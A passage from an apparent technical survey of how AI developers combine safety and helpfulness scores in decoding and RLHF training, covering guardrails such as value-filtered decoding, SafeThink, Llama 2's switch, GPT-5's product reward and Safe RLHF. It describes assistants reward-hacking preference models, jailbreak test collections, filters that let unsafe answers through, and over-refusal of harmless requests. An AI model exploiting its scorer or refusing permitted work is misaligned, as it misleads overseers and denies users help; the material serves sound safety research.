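With a threshold of 0.5, the filter in the cleaning example removes "start" and gives "never" a probability of 60 per cent and "always" 40 per cent, the same 3 to 2 ratio as in the unsteered assistant. Among all rules that exclude the tokens below the threshold, this filter has the smallest KL divergence from the unsteered assistant.

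**The bound on unnecessary interventions.** An intervention is unnecessary if the assistant's own answer would have turned out safe. To limit how often this happens, Einbinder and colleagues follow the odds that the answer will end up unsafe. Suppose the assistant answers a prompt safely 90 per cent of the time, so the odds of an unsafe answer start at 1 to 9. A value of 0.5 means even odds, a ninefold rise. Among answers that end safely, the average ratio of current odds to starting odds stays at 1 throughout. A quantity that is never negative and always averages 1 can reach 9 in at most one case in nine, so the filter disturbs at most 11 per cent of the safe answers. In general, if *p* is the chance of a safe answer, the limit for a prompt is

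*c*/(1 − *c*) · (1 − *p*)/*p*

Lowering the threshold to 0.3 reduces the limit to 4.8 per cent. On a prompt that the assistant answers safely only 20 per cent of the time, the same threshold gives a limit above 100 per cent, which has no effect.

This proof requires the true value, but a developer has only an estimate, so the researchers set the threshold *c* from data. They collect the assistant's safe answers to a set of prompts, record the lowest estimated value that each answer reaches, and place *c* so that only a chosen share α of these values falls below it. With 860 safe answers and α at 5 per cent, 42 may fall below. This works with any estimator, but a poor one lowers *c* and so gives less protection. It also assumes that future prompts resemble the calibration prompts, and attackers have good reason to write prompts that don't. The guarantee limits only how many safe answers the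 filter changes, not how many unsafe answers get through.

The value estimator is a small network that takes the assistant's internal state as input. It was trained on 5,000 prompts, each with 16 or 24 sampled answers that a Llama model had labelled safe or unsafe. The researchers checked 280 of these labels and agreed with 256. On Anthropic's comparison data, the estimator classified 93 per cent of answers correctly from their first quarter alone, about the same as from their last quarter. But most answers were safe, which inflates this figure. At a cut-off of 0.5, the estimator caught only 70 per cent of the unsafe answers from their first quarter, and 53 per cent on another dataset, BeaverTails.

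Einbinder and colleagues tested the filter on three assistants and three datasets against Controlled Decoding, ARGS and CARDS, which accepts each token with a probability that depends on its score. All four methods used the same value estimator. The table shows the filter's results on Anthropic's data with up to 40 draws per token. Without steering, 84 per cent of the answers were harmless.

| Permitted share of safe answers changed (α) | Answers left unchanged | Harmless | Helpful | Tokens per second |
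|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83% | 83% | 50% | 69 |
| 25% | 64% | 90% | 48% | 65 |
| 45% | 44% | 94% | 45% | 62 |
| 65% | 31% | 96% | 43% | 57 |
| 85% | 13% | 96% | 42% | 45 |

The strictest limit on interventions did not improve safety. To raise the share of harmless answers by about ten percentage points, the developer had to let the filter change up to 45 per cent of safe answers. Even then, the filter left 44 per cent of all answers unchanged, while the other three methods changed every answer. The filter's answers were also much closer in meaning to the originals.

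On Anthropic's data and BeaverTails, the filter's answers were about as helpful as those of competing methods at the same level of safety, and sometimes more helpful. On the third dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, the filter had no advantage in trading off safety and helpfulness, though its answers again stayed much closer to the assistant's own.

The judge was instructed to rate instructions for a crime as helpful if the user had asked for them, and a refusal or a safe alternative as unhelpful. Part of the fall in helpfulness from 50 to 42 per cent may therefore come from the filter preventing harmful answers, as intended. The same Llama model supplied the safety labels for training and judged the final answers, so the filter may have learned that model's mistakes without being marked down for them.

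A filter should tolerate errors in the value estimate better than the exponential rule. At β = 0.1, overrating a token by 0.1 multiplies its weight by 2.7, whereas the same error affects the filter only if it moves the token's estimate across the threshold. When the researchers added random noise to the estimates, the filter produced more harmless answers than Controlled Decoding in 14 of 15 comparisons. Part of the gap may come from their running Controlled Decoding at its weakest tested setting, which they chose to roughly match the filter's threshold.

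Like best-of-*N*, the fallback in step 4 never stops an answer. It was used in fewer than 10 per cent of cases, except in the most aggressive setting on Anthropic's data, where it was used in about 70 per cent. Changing a token can also make an answer worse. In one published example about home-made firebombs, the steered and unsteered answers opened the same way, but the unsteered assistant kept refusing while the steered one began to describe the weapon.

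### SafeThink and early correction

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so a guardrail can intervene between steps. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeThink, which scores the reasoning after each step. If the score falls below a threshold of 0, the system rejects the step, inserts the words "Wait, think safely" and has the model write the step again. The scores come mainly from the Llama Guard 3 classifier, rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

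Ghosal and colleagues tried this on six open models that reason about text and images, using four collections of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safety training). They counted an attack as successful if GPT-4 found harmful content in any of three responses, including the reasoning. On one collection, the success rate against the model R1-Onevision fell from 69 to 6 per cent. Accuracy on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning with images, fell only from 65.2 to 65.0 per cent. Replies took between 0.1 and 0.6 seconds longer on average.

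When the researchers switched SafeThink off after the first few steps, one to three corrected steps were usually enough to keep the rest of the response safe. They suggest that a harmful plan forms early and that later steps only add detail to it.

Without the inserted words, the researchers drew up to 20 versions of a single reasoning step and kept the safest, but on average even that one stayed below the threshold. With the words, two versions were enough. The exponential rule can also fail when safe continuations are very unlikely. If scores run from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, steering can multiply one token's odds against another by at most about 22,000, and methods that sample 40 candidates will almost never draw a token with a probability of one in a million. Changing the text before the next step can make a safe continuation likely again.

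The wording also mattered. "Wait, think again," for example, had little effect. Ghosal and colleagues chose the final phrase using 500 examples from the same four collections they used for the main tests, so the results may somewhat overstate how well the method works. The collections also predate SafeThink, so they contain no attacks designed to get around it.

### Where a higher safety score stops helping

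To see whether SafeThink should aim for the highest possible score, Ghosal and colleagues had one of the models write 20 responses to each of 500 jailbreak prompts. They sorted the responses into six groups by safety score, and GPT-4 judged how many in each group were safe. The safe share rose steeply as scores approached 0 and then levelled off at about 90 per cent, so above the threshold a higher score no longer meant a safer response.

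This means that a guardrail that picks the response with the highest safety score gains nothing from the last increases in that score, and pursuing them can make answers less accurate. When the researchers raised SafeThink's threshold from 0 to 0.3, safety barely improved, but R1-Onevision's accuracy on MathVista fell from 65.0 to 61.4 per cent and that of another model, LlamaV-o1, fell from 64.7 to 60.5. This supports filtering for safety first and then ranking by quality, as LaMDA did.

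At the plateau, about one response in ten also scores well but is still unsafe by GPT-4's judgement. No stricter threshold on the same score would remove these responses, so catching them requires a different check. The exact figure depends on the test, in which all the prompts were attacks and the score was a classifier's confidence in its label. Some of GPT-4's judgements may also be wrong. A preference model trained on comparisons could level off at a different point. The result doesn't depend on overoptimisation, since the model hadn't been trained to raise this score.

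### Steering or choosing among whole answers

The main differences in computation between the methods are how much text the assistant writes and how often the scorer runs. The table gives both for an answer of 256 tokens.

| Method | Tokens written | Texts scored | Wait before the first words can appear | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 4,096 | 16 | The whole answer | Finished text |
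| Best of 4 blocks, every 16 tokens | 1,024 | 64 | 16 tokens | Ability to continue a given text |
| Exponential rule, 40 candidates per token | 256 | 10,240 | 1 token | Token probabilities |

**Speed.** Scoring 10,240 texts with a large preference model would be far too slow for a chatbot. Value-filtered decoding avoids most of that work because it usually scores only one candidate per token. To score it, a small estimator reads the internal state that the assistant has to compute anyway before writing the next token. Decoding slows down mainly when the filter rejects many tokens, as the last column of the earlier table shows.

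**Memory.** Best-of-16 keeps working data for 16 answers if it writes them in parallel, while steering keeps it for one answer and a few short candidates. But a separate scorer must stay loaded alongside the assistant for the whole reply. A token-level reward model as large as the assistant can roughly double the memory needed for parameters, while a value function can be much smaller.

**Access.** A developer who rents an assistant from another company often receives only finished text, which is enough for best-of-*N* and LARA. The exponential rule needs the probabilities of the candidate tokens, and a token-level reward model must also divide text into the same tokens as the assistant. Value-filtered decoding needs the assistant's internal state, and SafeThink must be able to insert words into the assistant's reasoning. Methods that need more than finished text mostly suit developers who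 run the model themselves.

Steering lets the user read along as the assistant writes, but the system can't take back a sentence the user has already seen. If a mistake would be serious, the developer can hold back the steered answer until it is complete and then check its score against a threshold, though the user then has to wait longer.

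## Combining the safety score with the main reward in training

Selection and steering have to run again for every answer. If the preference model instead supplies part of the reward in training, the assistant's parameters change to reflect its scores. A rule combines each answer's main reward and safety score into a single number, *R*, and each training update makes answers with a high *R* more likely. Most recipes also subtract a multiple of the assistant's KL divergence from the reference model, which is the assistant as it was before this training.

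Because the update depends only on *R*, the combining rule determines what the assistant learns when the two scores conflict. In the cleaners example, response A, the clear warning, scored 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.95 for safety. Response B, the instructions for making the gas, scored 0.9 and 0.1. Response C, the flat refusal, scored 0.1 and 1.0, and response D, the vague advice, scored 0.4 and 0.9.

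### The weighted sum

The simplest rule gives helpfulness a weight *w* and safety the rest:

*R* = *w* · *r*<sub>help</sub> + (1 − *w*) · *r*<sub>safe</sub>

This trades the two qualities at a fixed rate. At *w* = 0.9, one point of helpfulness counts as much as nine points of safety. B scores 0.1 higher than A on helpfulness, which offsets a safety deficit of up to 0.9. B's deficit is 0.85, so its combined score is slightly higher, at 0.82 to A's 0.815.

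A has the highest total for any *w* between about 0.07 and 0.89. But the same weight applies to every prompt, and one that works for this question can fail on another. If the only safe answer the assistant can write is the flat refusal, for example, B scores 0.8 higher on helpfulness and has the higher total at any *w* above 0.53.

The sum works with scores that have no fixed zero, but it is sensitive to scale. If a retrained helpfulness model's scores are spread twice as widely, helpfulness counts twice as much even though *w* hasn't changed. OpenAI's Rule Based Rewards method also uses a weighted sum, and it handles this problem by fitting the weights to a particular helpfulness model.

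In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) tested how much the choice of weight matters by training a 7-billion-parameter assistant with seven different weights on a harm score, from 0.01 to 100. They had GPT-4 compare each result with the original assistant. Weights of 0.5 or less and 5 or more improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than a method that adjusts the weight during training.

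### Llama 2's switch

In 2023 Meta used only one of the two scores for each answer. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, give the rule as

*R* = *r*<sub>safe</sub> if the prompt is tagged as risky or *r*<sub>safe</sub> is below 0.15

*R* = *r*<sub>help</sub> otherwise

Both scores run from 0 to 1. The team had tagged the prompts in its training set that might lead to unsafe answers. Before training, it converted *R* to log-odds and standardised the result, which made training more stable and kept the reward in proportion to the KL penalty.

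If the cleaners question has no tag, B's reward is its safety score of 0.1, because that score is below the threshold. The other three answers get their helpfulness scores as rewards, and A, the useful warning, gets the highest at 0.8. If the question has a tag, all four answers get their safety scores as rewards, and the flat refusal gets the highest at 1.0.

On Meta's safety test set, 89 per cent of the answers that scored below 0.15 were unsafe, but this threshold caught only 55 per cent of all the unsafe answers. The misses don't matter for tagged prompts, because the safety score applies anyway. On an untagged prompt, an unsafe answer that scores just above the threshold gets its full helpfulness score. If B's safety score were 0.16, its reward would rise from 0.1 to 0.9.

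Touvron and colleagues varied the amount of safety data in training from none to about 100,000 examples, alongside 900,000 examples on helpfulness, but did not test the switch separately. With more safety data, the average safety score rose substantially and the average helpfulness score stayed the same, both as measured by Meta's own preference models. Over-refusal also increased. With all the safety data, the assistant wrongly refused only about 0.05 per cent of ordinary requests, but a far larger share of 210 harmless requests that the team had written to look dangerous, such as one for a sweet called Christmas Crack.

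Touvron and colleagues at Meta also used the safety score to choose training examples. They had the assistant answer adversarial prompts with an added instruction to be safe and responsible, then trained it to give the same answers without the instruction. The instruction sometimes made good answers vague, so they kept a new answer only if the safety model scored it higher than the original.

### Reasoning models and routing by prompt

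A reasoning model's main reward usually comes from a task check. Many prompts have no such check, and for those a preference model can supply the reward. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe a system in which the type of prompt determines the scorer:

| Prompt | Scorer | Text that it scores |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, coding or logic | A rule-based check | The final result |
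| General, from the helpfulness set | Helpfulness model | The final summary |
| General, from the safety set | Safety model | The reasoning and the summary |

The team also added rewards for the correct format and for keeping to one language. It avoided using preference models on the reasoning tasks because assistants had learned to exploit such models in long training runs, and because retraining them takes a lot of computation.

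DeepSeek trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of answers. Its earlier V3 model judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order, and DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear average difference. It also kept chosen and rejected answers similar in length overall, which addresses the length bias described earlier. It trained the safety model pointwise on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe.

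The helpfulness model scores only the summary, so that its scores interfere as little as possible with how the assistant solves a problem. The safety model scores both the reasoning and the summary. This makes sense for a published model whose reasoning anyone can read, since dangerous instructions are just as dangerous in either place.

Routing avoids choosing a weight, but it never combines the two scores for the same answer. In the cleaners example, B wins if the question is in the helpfulness set and C wins if it is in the safety set, so neither route favours A. The assistant can still learn to give answers like A if what it learns about helpfulness on other prompts carries over. Sorting the prompts is also part of the guardrail, because a request for working malware gets no safety score if it ends up among the coding tasks.

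The training algorithm can make small differences in safety more important than they should be. DeepSeek uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to the same prompt, 16 in this case, and converts each reward into an advantage:

advantage = (*R* − average *R* of the group) / standard deviation of *R* in the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose the group consists of A, C and D, all of which are safe. Their safety scores of 0.95, 1.0 and 0.9 become advantages of 0, 1.22 and −1.22. Training then strongly favors C, the flat refusal, although it scores only 0.05 higher than A, a difference that may be just noise in the safety model. If B is also in the group, the advantages of A and C are 0.57 and 0.71, and training mainly makes B less likely.

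The preference models also enter training late. In DeepSeek-R1's second stage of reinforcement learning, Guo and colleagues included general prompts and preference scores only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps. They found that training with preference scores for longer could lead the assistant to exploit the scorer. Amazon's recipe also puts its preference reward last, for the same reason.

Even this short period changed the assistant's answers to open-ended requests. Over the whole second stage, its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark, rose from 62.1 to 87.6 per cent, while its accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition rose from 78.1 to 79.8 per cent. These figures don't separate the effect of the preference scores from that of the other rewards. The researchers rate the finished model's safety as moderate, about level with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and say that it reaches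 a high standard only when combined with an external risk-control system.

### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a rule that uses both scores for every answer to a safety-related prompt. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) define the reward as

*R* = *r*<sub>help</sub> · *r*<sub>safe</sub>

Both scores run from 0 to 1 and apply only to the final answer, not the reasoning. An answer that fully complies with the safety policy gets a safety score of 1, one with a minor violation gets something in between, and one with a severe violation gets 0. An answer with a severe violation therefore gets no reward, however helpful it is.

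Under this rule, an answer must do well on both the main reward and the safety score to score highly. In the cleaners example, A gets 0.76, D 0.36, C 0.10 and B 0.09. The flat refusal only narrowly beats the dangerous answer, and both are far behind the warning.

When the assistant can't safely fulfil a request, it can still score for helpfulness, because the score counts indirect help as well as direct help with the task. Indirect help includes clearly explaining the refusal and suggesting something safer. A refusal with useful alternatives might score 0.5 for helpfulness and 1.0 for safety, which gives it five times the reward of C. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a user asks about the current and wiring needed to ignite a firework from a distance. OpenAI's earlier o3 model did all the calculations, while GPT-5 declined to give figures, pointed to the relevant safety standards and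 offered to draft a list of questions for the manufacturer.

Multiplying the scores still allows greater helpfulness to make up for lower safety. An answer that scores 0.9 for both gets a reward of 0.81, slightly more than the 0.8 for an answer that scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. Multiplication also requires scores with a meaningful zero, so a developer can't directly multiply two scores from Bradley–Terry training. If an answer scored −2 for helpfulness and −3 for safety, its reward would be 6. DeepMind's Sparrow converted its preference score to a probability for this reason.

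To test the approach, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one to refuse unsafe requests and the other to give safe completions. A reasoning model graded four answers to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The safe-completion version was safer on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and about equally safe on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones. On malicious requests, its safe answers scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4.

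Human reviewers compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour without seeing OpenAI's policy:

| Comparison | Answers rated safe | Answer judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training / safe completions, similar models | 87% / 90% | 30% / 53% |
| o3 / GPT-5 Thinking | 85% / 90% | 32% / 56% |

GPT-5's remaining errors were also less serious. On 620 prompts about biological risks, the grader rated 14.7 per cent of its unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's. But the two models differ in many other ways, so the first row is better evidence for the method. Even in that experiment, the training examples changed along with the reward, and the comparison was with refusal training. It therefore doesn't show whether multiplying the scores works better than a well-chosen weighted sum.

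### A veto that only removes reward

A safety signal can become a target if passing the check earns a reward. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, by Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), avoids this by using its checks only as a veto. The paper trains an image generator, and the checks are for exploitation of the preference model rather than unsafe content. After a first training run, the researchers found that the generator added garbled text nobody had requested and drifted towards photographic realism when the prompt asked for another style. A vision-language model now checks for both, but only on prompts where they would be faults.

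The rule starts from the standardised preference score *z*, which is positive for above-average images. If a detector finds a violation, *v* is 1, and otherwise it is 0:

*z*′ = *z* − *v* · max(*z*, 0)

If an image has a violation, a score of 1.1 becomes 0 and a score of −0.5 stays as it is. If an image doesn't, its score doesn't change.

The researchers had Gemini 3.5 Flash compare each trained model's images with those of the original model on 1,000 prompts. The model trained with the veto won 63.5 per cent of the comparisons, while the model trained with a bonus reward for passing the detectors won only 52.6 per cent. A model trained without detectors won 64.2 per cent, so the veto avoided the damage caused by the bonus but did not raise overall quality above that of training without detectors. A second judge, GPT-5.4, also strongly preferred the veto to the bonus and rated the veto about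 equal to training without detectors. Each result comes from a single training run, and Ban and colleagues tried only one weight for the bonus.

Applying the same formula to safety could lead training to favour a dangerous answer. In the cleaners example, the standardised helpfulness scores are 0.78 for A, 1.09 for B, −1.41 for C and −0.47 for D. If a safety score below 0.5 triggers the veto, B drops to 0 and A ranks first. But B still ranks above the vague advice and the flat refusal, because both have negative scores. If the assistant writes only answers like B, C and D, training will favour the dangerous one. A safety veto would have to push the unsafe answer's score below those of the acceptable answers.

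### Safe RLHF's limit on harm

Developers usually find it easier to say how much harm is acceptable than to choose a weight for the safety score. LARA, the selection method described earlier, calculates the weight from a limit on harm without retraining the assistant. Safe RLHF applies the same idea during training, when the weight has to be updated as the assistant's answers change.

Crowdworkers first marked each answer as safe or unsafe. An answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They then ranked answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Separating the questions made the task clearer. Workers agreed with one another 69 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 67 per cent on safety, compared with 62 per cent when they gave a single overall preference.

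**The cost model.** The helpfulness model uses the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. A second model gives each answer a cost *c*, which is higher for more harmful answers, and learns from a loss with two parts:

comparison part: log(1 + e^(*c*(less harmful) − *c*(more harmful)))

label part: log(1 + e^(−*u* · *c*)) for each of the two answers

where *u* is 1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The total combines the pairwise and pointwise losses from the section on how preference models learn. Suppose an unsafe answer has a cost of 1 and a safe one a cost of −1. The comparison part is 0.127, and the label part adds 0.313 for each answer, which makes 0.753. As in pointwise training, the labels fix the zero point, so that positive costs mean unsafe and negative ones safe, and the comparisons rank answers within each group.

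Training the cost model on comparisons helped. When Dai and colleagues replaced the cost model with a plain safety classifier, the assistant became harmless much more slowly.

**The limit and the multiplier.** The researchers wanted every answer to have a cost of at most 0. Since reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that for every possible answer, they limited the average cost instead:

maximise the average of *r*(*x*, *y*), subject to the average of *c*(*x*, *y*) ≤ −*d*

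A larger *d* makes the limit stricter. In training, each answer's reward is *r* − λ · *c*. The multiplier λ rises while the average cost is above the limit, which increases the penalty for harm, and falls once the assistant meets the limit. This adjustment reduces the risk that training keeps putting heavy weight on safety long after the assistant is safe enough.

The researchers started with Alpaca-7B, a small assistant that often gave harmful answers, and trained it in three rounds. In each round, they collected new answers and labels, retrained both scorers and then trained the assistant. From the second round on, they also attacked the latest version themselves and added the prompts that exposed new weaknesses. The share of answers to the evaluation prompts that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08 per cent to 2.45 per cent.

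Helpfulness improved at the same time. When human evaluators compared the first and last assistants, the last one led by 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness, equivalent to winning about 89 and 80 per cent of comparisons on the usual Elo scale. In the third round, when the assistant already met the limit comfortably, most of the gain was in helpfulness.

Much of the overall improvement may come from the new prompts and labels, which any combining rule could have used. The comparison with the seven fixed weights is better evidence for the multiplier, though it used GPT-4 as the judge. The experiments also covered only single questions and answers, not longer conversations.

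### What a limit on the average permits

Suppose cost is one minus the safety score and the limit on average cost is 0.1. A then has a cost of 0.05 and B has a cost of 0.9. The penalised reward favours A when 0.85 · λ exceeds B's 0.1 lead in the main reward, which happens when λ is above about 0.12.

In *Safety as a Budget*, Han (2026) gives a simple rule for updating the multiplier:

new λ = λ + 0.5 · (average cost − limit)

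with λ kept between 0 and 10. Imagine an assistant that always switches at once to the answer with the highest penalised reward. At λ = 0 it writes B, and λ jumps to 0.4. It then writes A, which is slightly better than the limit requires, so λ falls by 0.025 at each step. When λ drops to 0.1, B wins again and λ jumps to 0.5. From then on, the pattern repeats with 16 steps of A and one of B. The average cost is exactly 0.1.

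The update rule is working correctly here. An assistant that always wrote A would stay below the limit, and writing B once in every 17 answers brings it up to the limit. This raises average helpfulness from 0.8 to about 0.806, the highest value the limit allows. A real assistant changes more gradually and answers many different prompts, but, as with LARA, very safe answers to some prompts can still offset dangerous answers to others.

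**A fixed penalty.** Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, replace the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only while the average is above the limit:

average *r* − λ · max(average *c* − limit, 0)

They prove that a large enough λ keeps the best assistant under this rule from exceeding the limit by more than a chosen amount. For example, if rewards lie between −1 and 1, a λ of 100 keeps the excess to at most 0.01. In practice, they use a moderate λ without calculating the value the proof requires. Human evaluators preferred the method's answers to those of competing methods in about 60 per cent of comparisons, for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

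This still limits only the average, as Pandit and colleagues acknowledge. In the cleaners example, any λ above 0.12 leads to the same solution, in which the model gives B once in 17 answers. Pandit and colleagues decided against a strict limit on every answer because training would then depend on the worst violations and become brittle. A milder option would be to apply the maximum to each answer before averaging. B would then be penalized for its own excess of 0.8, A's margin below the limit could not offset that penalty, and the model would always choose A with a λ above 0.125.

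Pandit and colleagues also replace the cost model with a classifier trained only on safe and unsafe labels. They argue that comparisons can raise the cost of a safe answer just because other answers are even safer. Five answers to a prompt give ten comparisons but only five labels, so the comparisons could outweigh the labels if each label enters the loss only once. In Dai and colleagues' formula, however, both answers' labels enter with every comparison, so the labels and comparisons grow in influence at the same rate.

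Their examples of individual errors are more convincing. In one, a user writing a novel with a prison break asked how a character could realistically pick a lock. The response said this isn't possible without a lockpick, so the character should call a locksmith or wait. Safe RLHF's cost model rated this harmless advice as unsafe, apparently because of the words it contained.

**Limits on two rates.** Han directly limits how often the assistant gives real help with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones (over-refusal), with a separate multiplier for each. The target for both rates is 10 per cent. This doesn't rule out individual harmful answers either, but it makes explicit how many the developer accepts.

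Han tried this with a small model that processes text and images, and it failed at first for two reasons. The first was that the scorer ranked answers well but overestimated refusals, putting the average refusal rate at 18 per cent when the true rate was 2 per cent. With that 16-point error, the measured rate could fall to 10 per cent only if the true rate were −6 per cent, which is impossible. The refusal multiplier therefore kept rising and discouraged refusals unnecessarily, which weakened the limit on harm.

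The other problem was GRPO. On harmful prompts, the main reward was 1 − *p*, where *p* is the estimated probability that the answer is harmful. With the penalty, the reward becomes

*R* = 1 − (1 + λ) · *p*

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. Both the differences and the standard deviation contain the factor 1 + λ, so it cancels, and the size of the multiplier does not affect the update.

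Han corrected the level with a few hundred labelled answers, which brought the error down to about one percentage point. The correction applies only to the penalty and the measured rate, because in the main reward it would erase small but useful differences between answers. To solve the second problem, the method standardises the reward and the penalty separately before combining them. The results are averages over three training runs:

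| Training | Harmful answers, 1,037 adversarial prompts | Refusals, 100 harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO, no limits | 8.9% | 1.3% |
| Limits, separate standardisation, uncorrected scores | 7.6% | 2.7% |
| Limits, separate standardisation, corrected scores | 4.8% | 4.0% |

The harm rate fell in every run, though refusals of harmless requests increased slightly. Instructing the original model to decline harmful requests also reduced the harm rate, to 5.0 per cent, but the model then refused 25 per cent of harmless requests.

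Han's tests also show that a fixed weight can be unreliable. With one scorer, 8.1 per cent of answers were harmful with a fixed multiplier of 2, close to the 7.6 per cent achieved with the limit. A fixed multiplier of 1.42, the value at which the adjustable multiplier had settled, gave 12.0 per cent, hardly better than no penalty. With another scorer, the fixed multiplier of 2 gave 9.7 per cent, while the corrected limit gave 7.1 per cent. These comparisons come from single runs of a 2-billion-parameter model, so the exact figures may not apply to larger assistants.

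### The rules when the safety model is wrong

The calculations so far assume that the safety model correctly classifies B as dangerous. Suppose it mistakenly gives B a safety score of 0.6 instead of 0.1, perhaps because the instructions are worded as a warning. The table shows which answer then gets the highest reward under each rule.

| Rule | B's safety score is 0.1 | B's safety score is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
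| Weighted sum, equal weights | A | A |
| Weighted sum, 0.9 on helpfulness | B | B |
| Switch, prompt not tagged | A | B |
| Switch, prompt tagged | C | C |
| Routing to the helpfulness model | B | B |
| Routing to the safety model | C | C |
| Product | A | A |
| Veto below a safety score of 0.5 | A | B |
| Constraint, with λ at 0.2 | A | B |

The switch and the veto fail because the incorrect safety score is above their thresholds, where safety no longer affects the reward. The product still ranks A above B, 0.76 to 0.54, because B's lower safety score reduces its reward.

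The constraint can partly recover. B's apparent cost of 0.4 is still above the limit of 0.1, so λ rises until it passes 0.29 and A gets the higher reward again. But the same limit now permits B once in seven answers instead of once in 17. If the safety model gave B more than 0.9, B would appear to meet the limit by itself. λ would then fall to zero, and the dangerous answer would get the highest reward.

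## How optimisation exploits the model's errors

Choosing, steering and training all search for answers with high scores, and a harder search finds more answers that the preference model overrates. This can lead to overoptimisation, where the score keeps rising after the real quality or safety of the answers has begun to fall.

### When score and quality diverge

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human ratings at every stage would have cost too much, so a large preference model stood in for the true standard. Smaller preference models learned from its labels. The researchers then optimised an assistant against a small model and tracked how the large one scored the answers. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting assistant, the true score changed by roughly

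best-of-*N*: *d* · (*a* − *b* · *d*)

reinforcement learning: *d* · (*a* − *b* · log *d*)

with the constants *a* and *b* fitted separately for each method. The best-of-*N* curve peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*) and returns to its starting level at *d* = *a*/*b*. Suppose *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.2. The peak then comes at a KL divergence of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 draws, and losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion. Training has no such natural brake, because each update builds on the one before.

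Current models show the same pattern in training. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen assistant for 200 steps on each of two tasks. One was replying to patients as a counsellor, with rewards from a preference model built on psychologists' judgements, and the other was writing short stories. Both preference scores climbed steadily, but performance on outside benchmarks peaked and then fell, from 3.69 to 3.37 for counselling and from 58.9 to 54.8 for story writing.

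Training had given the assistant habits that the preference models overrated. By the end, about 60 per cent of the counselling replies began with "Okay", up from almost none, and nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. A single "Okay" is harmless, and a preference model that scores replies one at a time cannot detect the repetition. Baldo and colleagues therefore tried training on conversations of up to four replies, so that the preference model had the assistant's earlier replies as context, but the benchmark score still rose and then fell.

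The habits also spread to the assistant's reasoning, which the preference model never scored. The share of the reasoning that named WritingPrompts, the forum the story prompts came from, grew from 1 to 59 per cent.

### Filtering for safety, then ranking for quality

LaMDA drops unsafe answers and ranks the rest, using two imperfect scores in sequence. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) shows how the errors of the two scores combine. In the paper's version, the system draws *N* answers, a preference model ranks those that pass the safety filter, and the user gets a fallback if none pass.

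Suppose the filter admits 40 of every 100 answers, and one of those 40 is unsafe. If the system picked an admitted answer at random, it would return an unsafe one 2.5 per cent of the time, however many answers it drew. Wachi and colleagues call this contamination, and only a better filter can reduce it. The ranker can raise the rate further by favouring unsafe answers among those admitted, which they call amplification.

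In the worst case, the one admitted unsafe answer in 100 outscores every safe answer. It then wins whenever it turns up, so the chance of returning an unsafe answer is at least

1 − 0.99^*N*

This is 10 per cent for 10 draws, 63 per cent for 100 and 99 per cent for 500.

The unsafe answers don't have to beat every safe one. For any score *t*, let *A* be the chance that a single draw is safe, passes the filter and scores above *t*, and let *B* be the same chance for an unsafe draw. An unsafe answer wins if at least one unsafe draw and no safe draw gets above *t*, so its chance of winning is at least

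(1 − *A*)^*N* − (1 − *A* − *B*)^*N*

With *A* at 0.1 per cent and *B* at 1 per cent, this gives 57 per cent for 100 draws. As *N* grows, the winning score rises, and the outcome depends on which group has more answers at the very top of the ranking. If unsafe answers increasingly dominate there, the chance of returning one can approach 100 per cent.

Good average accuracy does not prevent optimisation from exploiting a model's errors. Suppose an assistant gives an unsafe answer once in 1,000 draws, a filter wrongly admits it, and a ranker slightly prefers it to the safe answers. The filter and ranker both have tiny average errors because this answer is so rare. But with 3,000 draws, the system returns the unsafe answer 95 per cent of the time.

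A simulation by Wachi and colleagues separates the effect of drawing more answers from that of ranking errors. It uses the proportions in the example above and sets true quality at 0.8 for safe answers and 0.2 for the admitted unsafe ones. The ranker's errors had a standard deviation of 0.2 on safe answers and 1.0 on unsafe ones. The share of unsafe answers returned rose from 2.3 per cent with one draw to 99.96 per cent with 8,192. When the researchers reduced the standard deviation on unsafe answers to 0.2 as well, the share fell to zero by 32 draws. Drawing more answers therefore helps if the ranker is equally reliable on both groups, but does harm if it sometimes greatly overrates unsafe answers.

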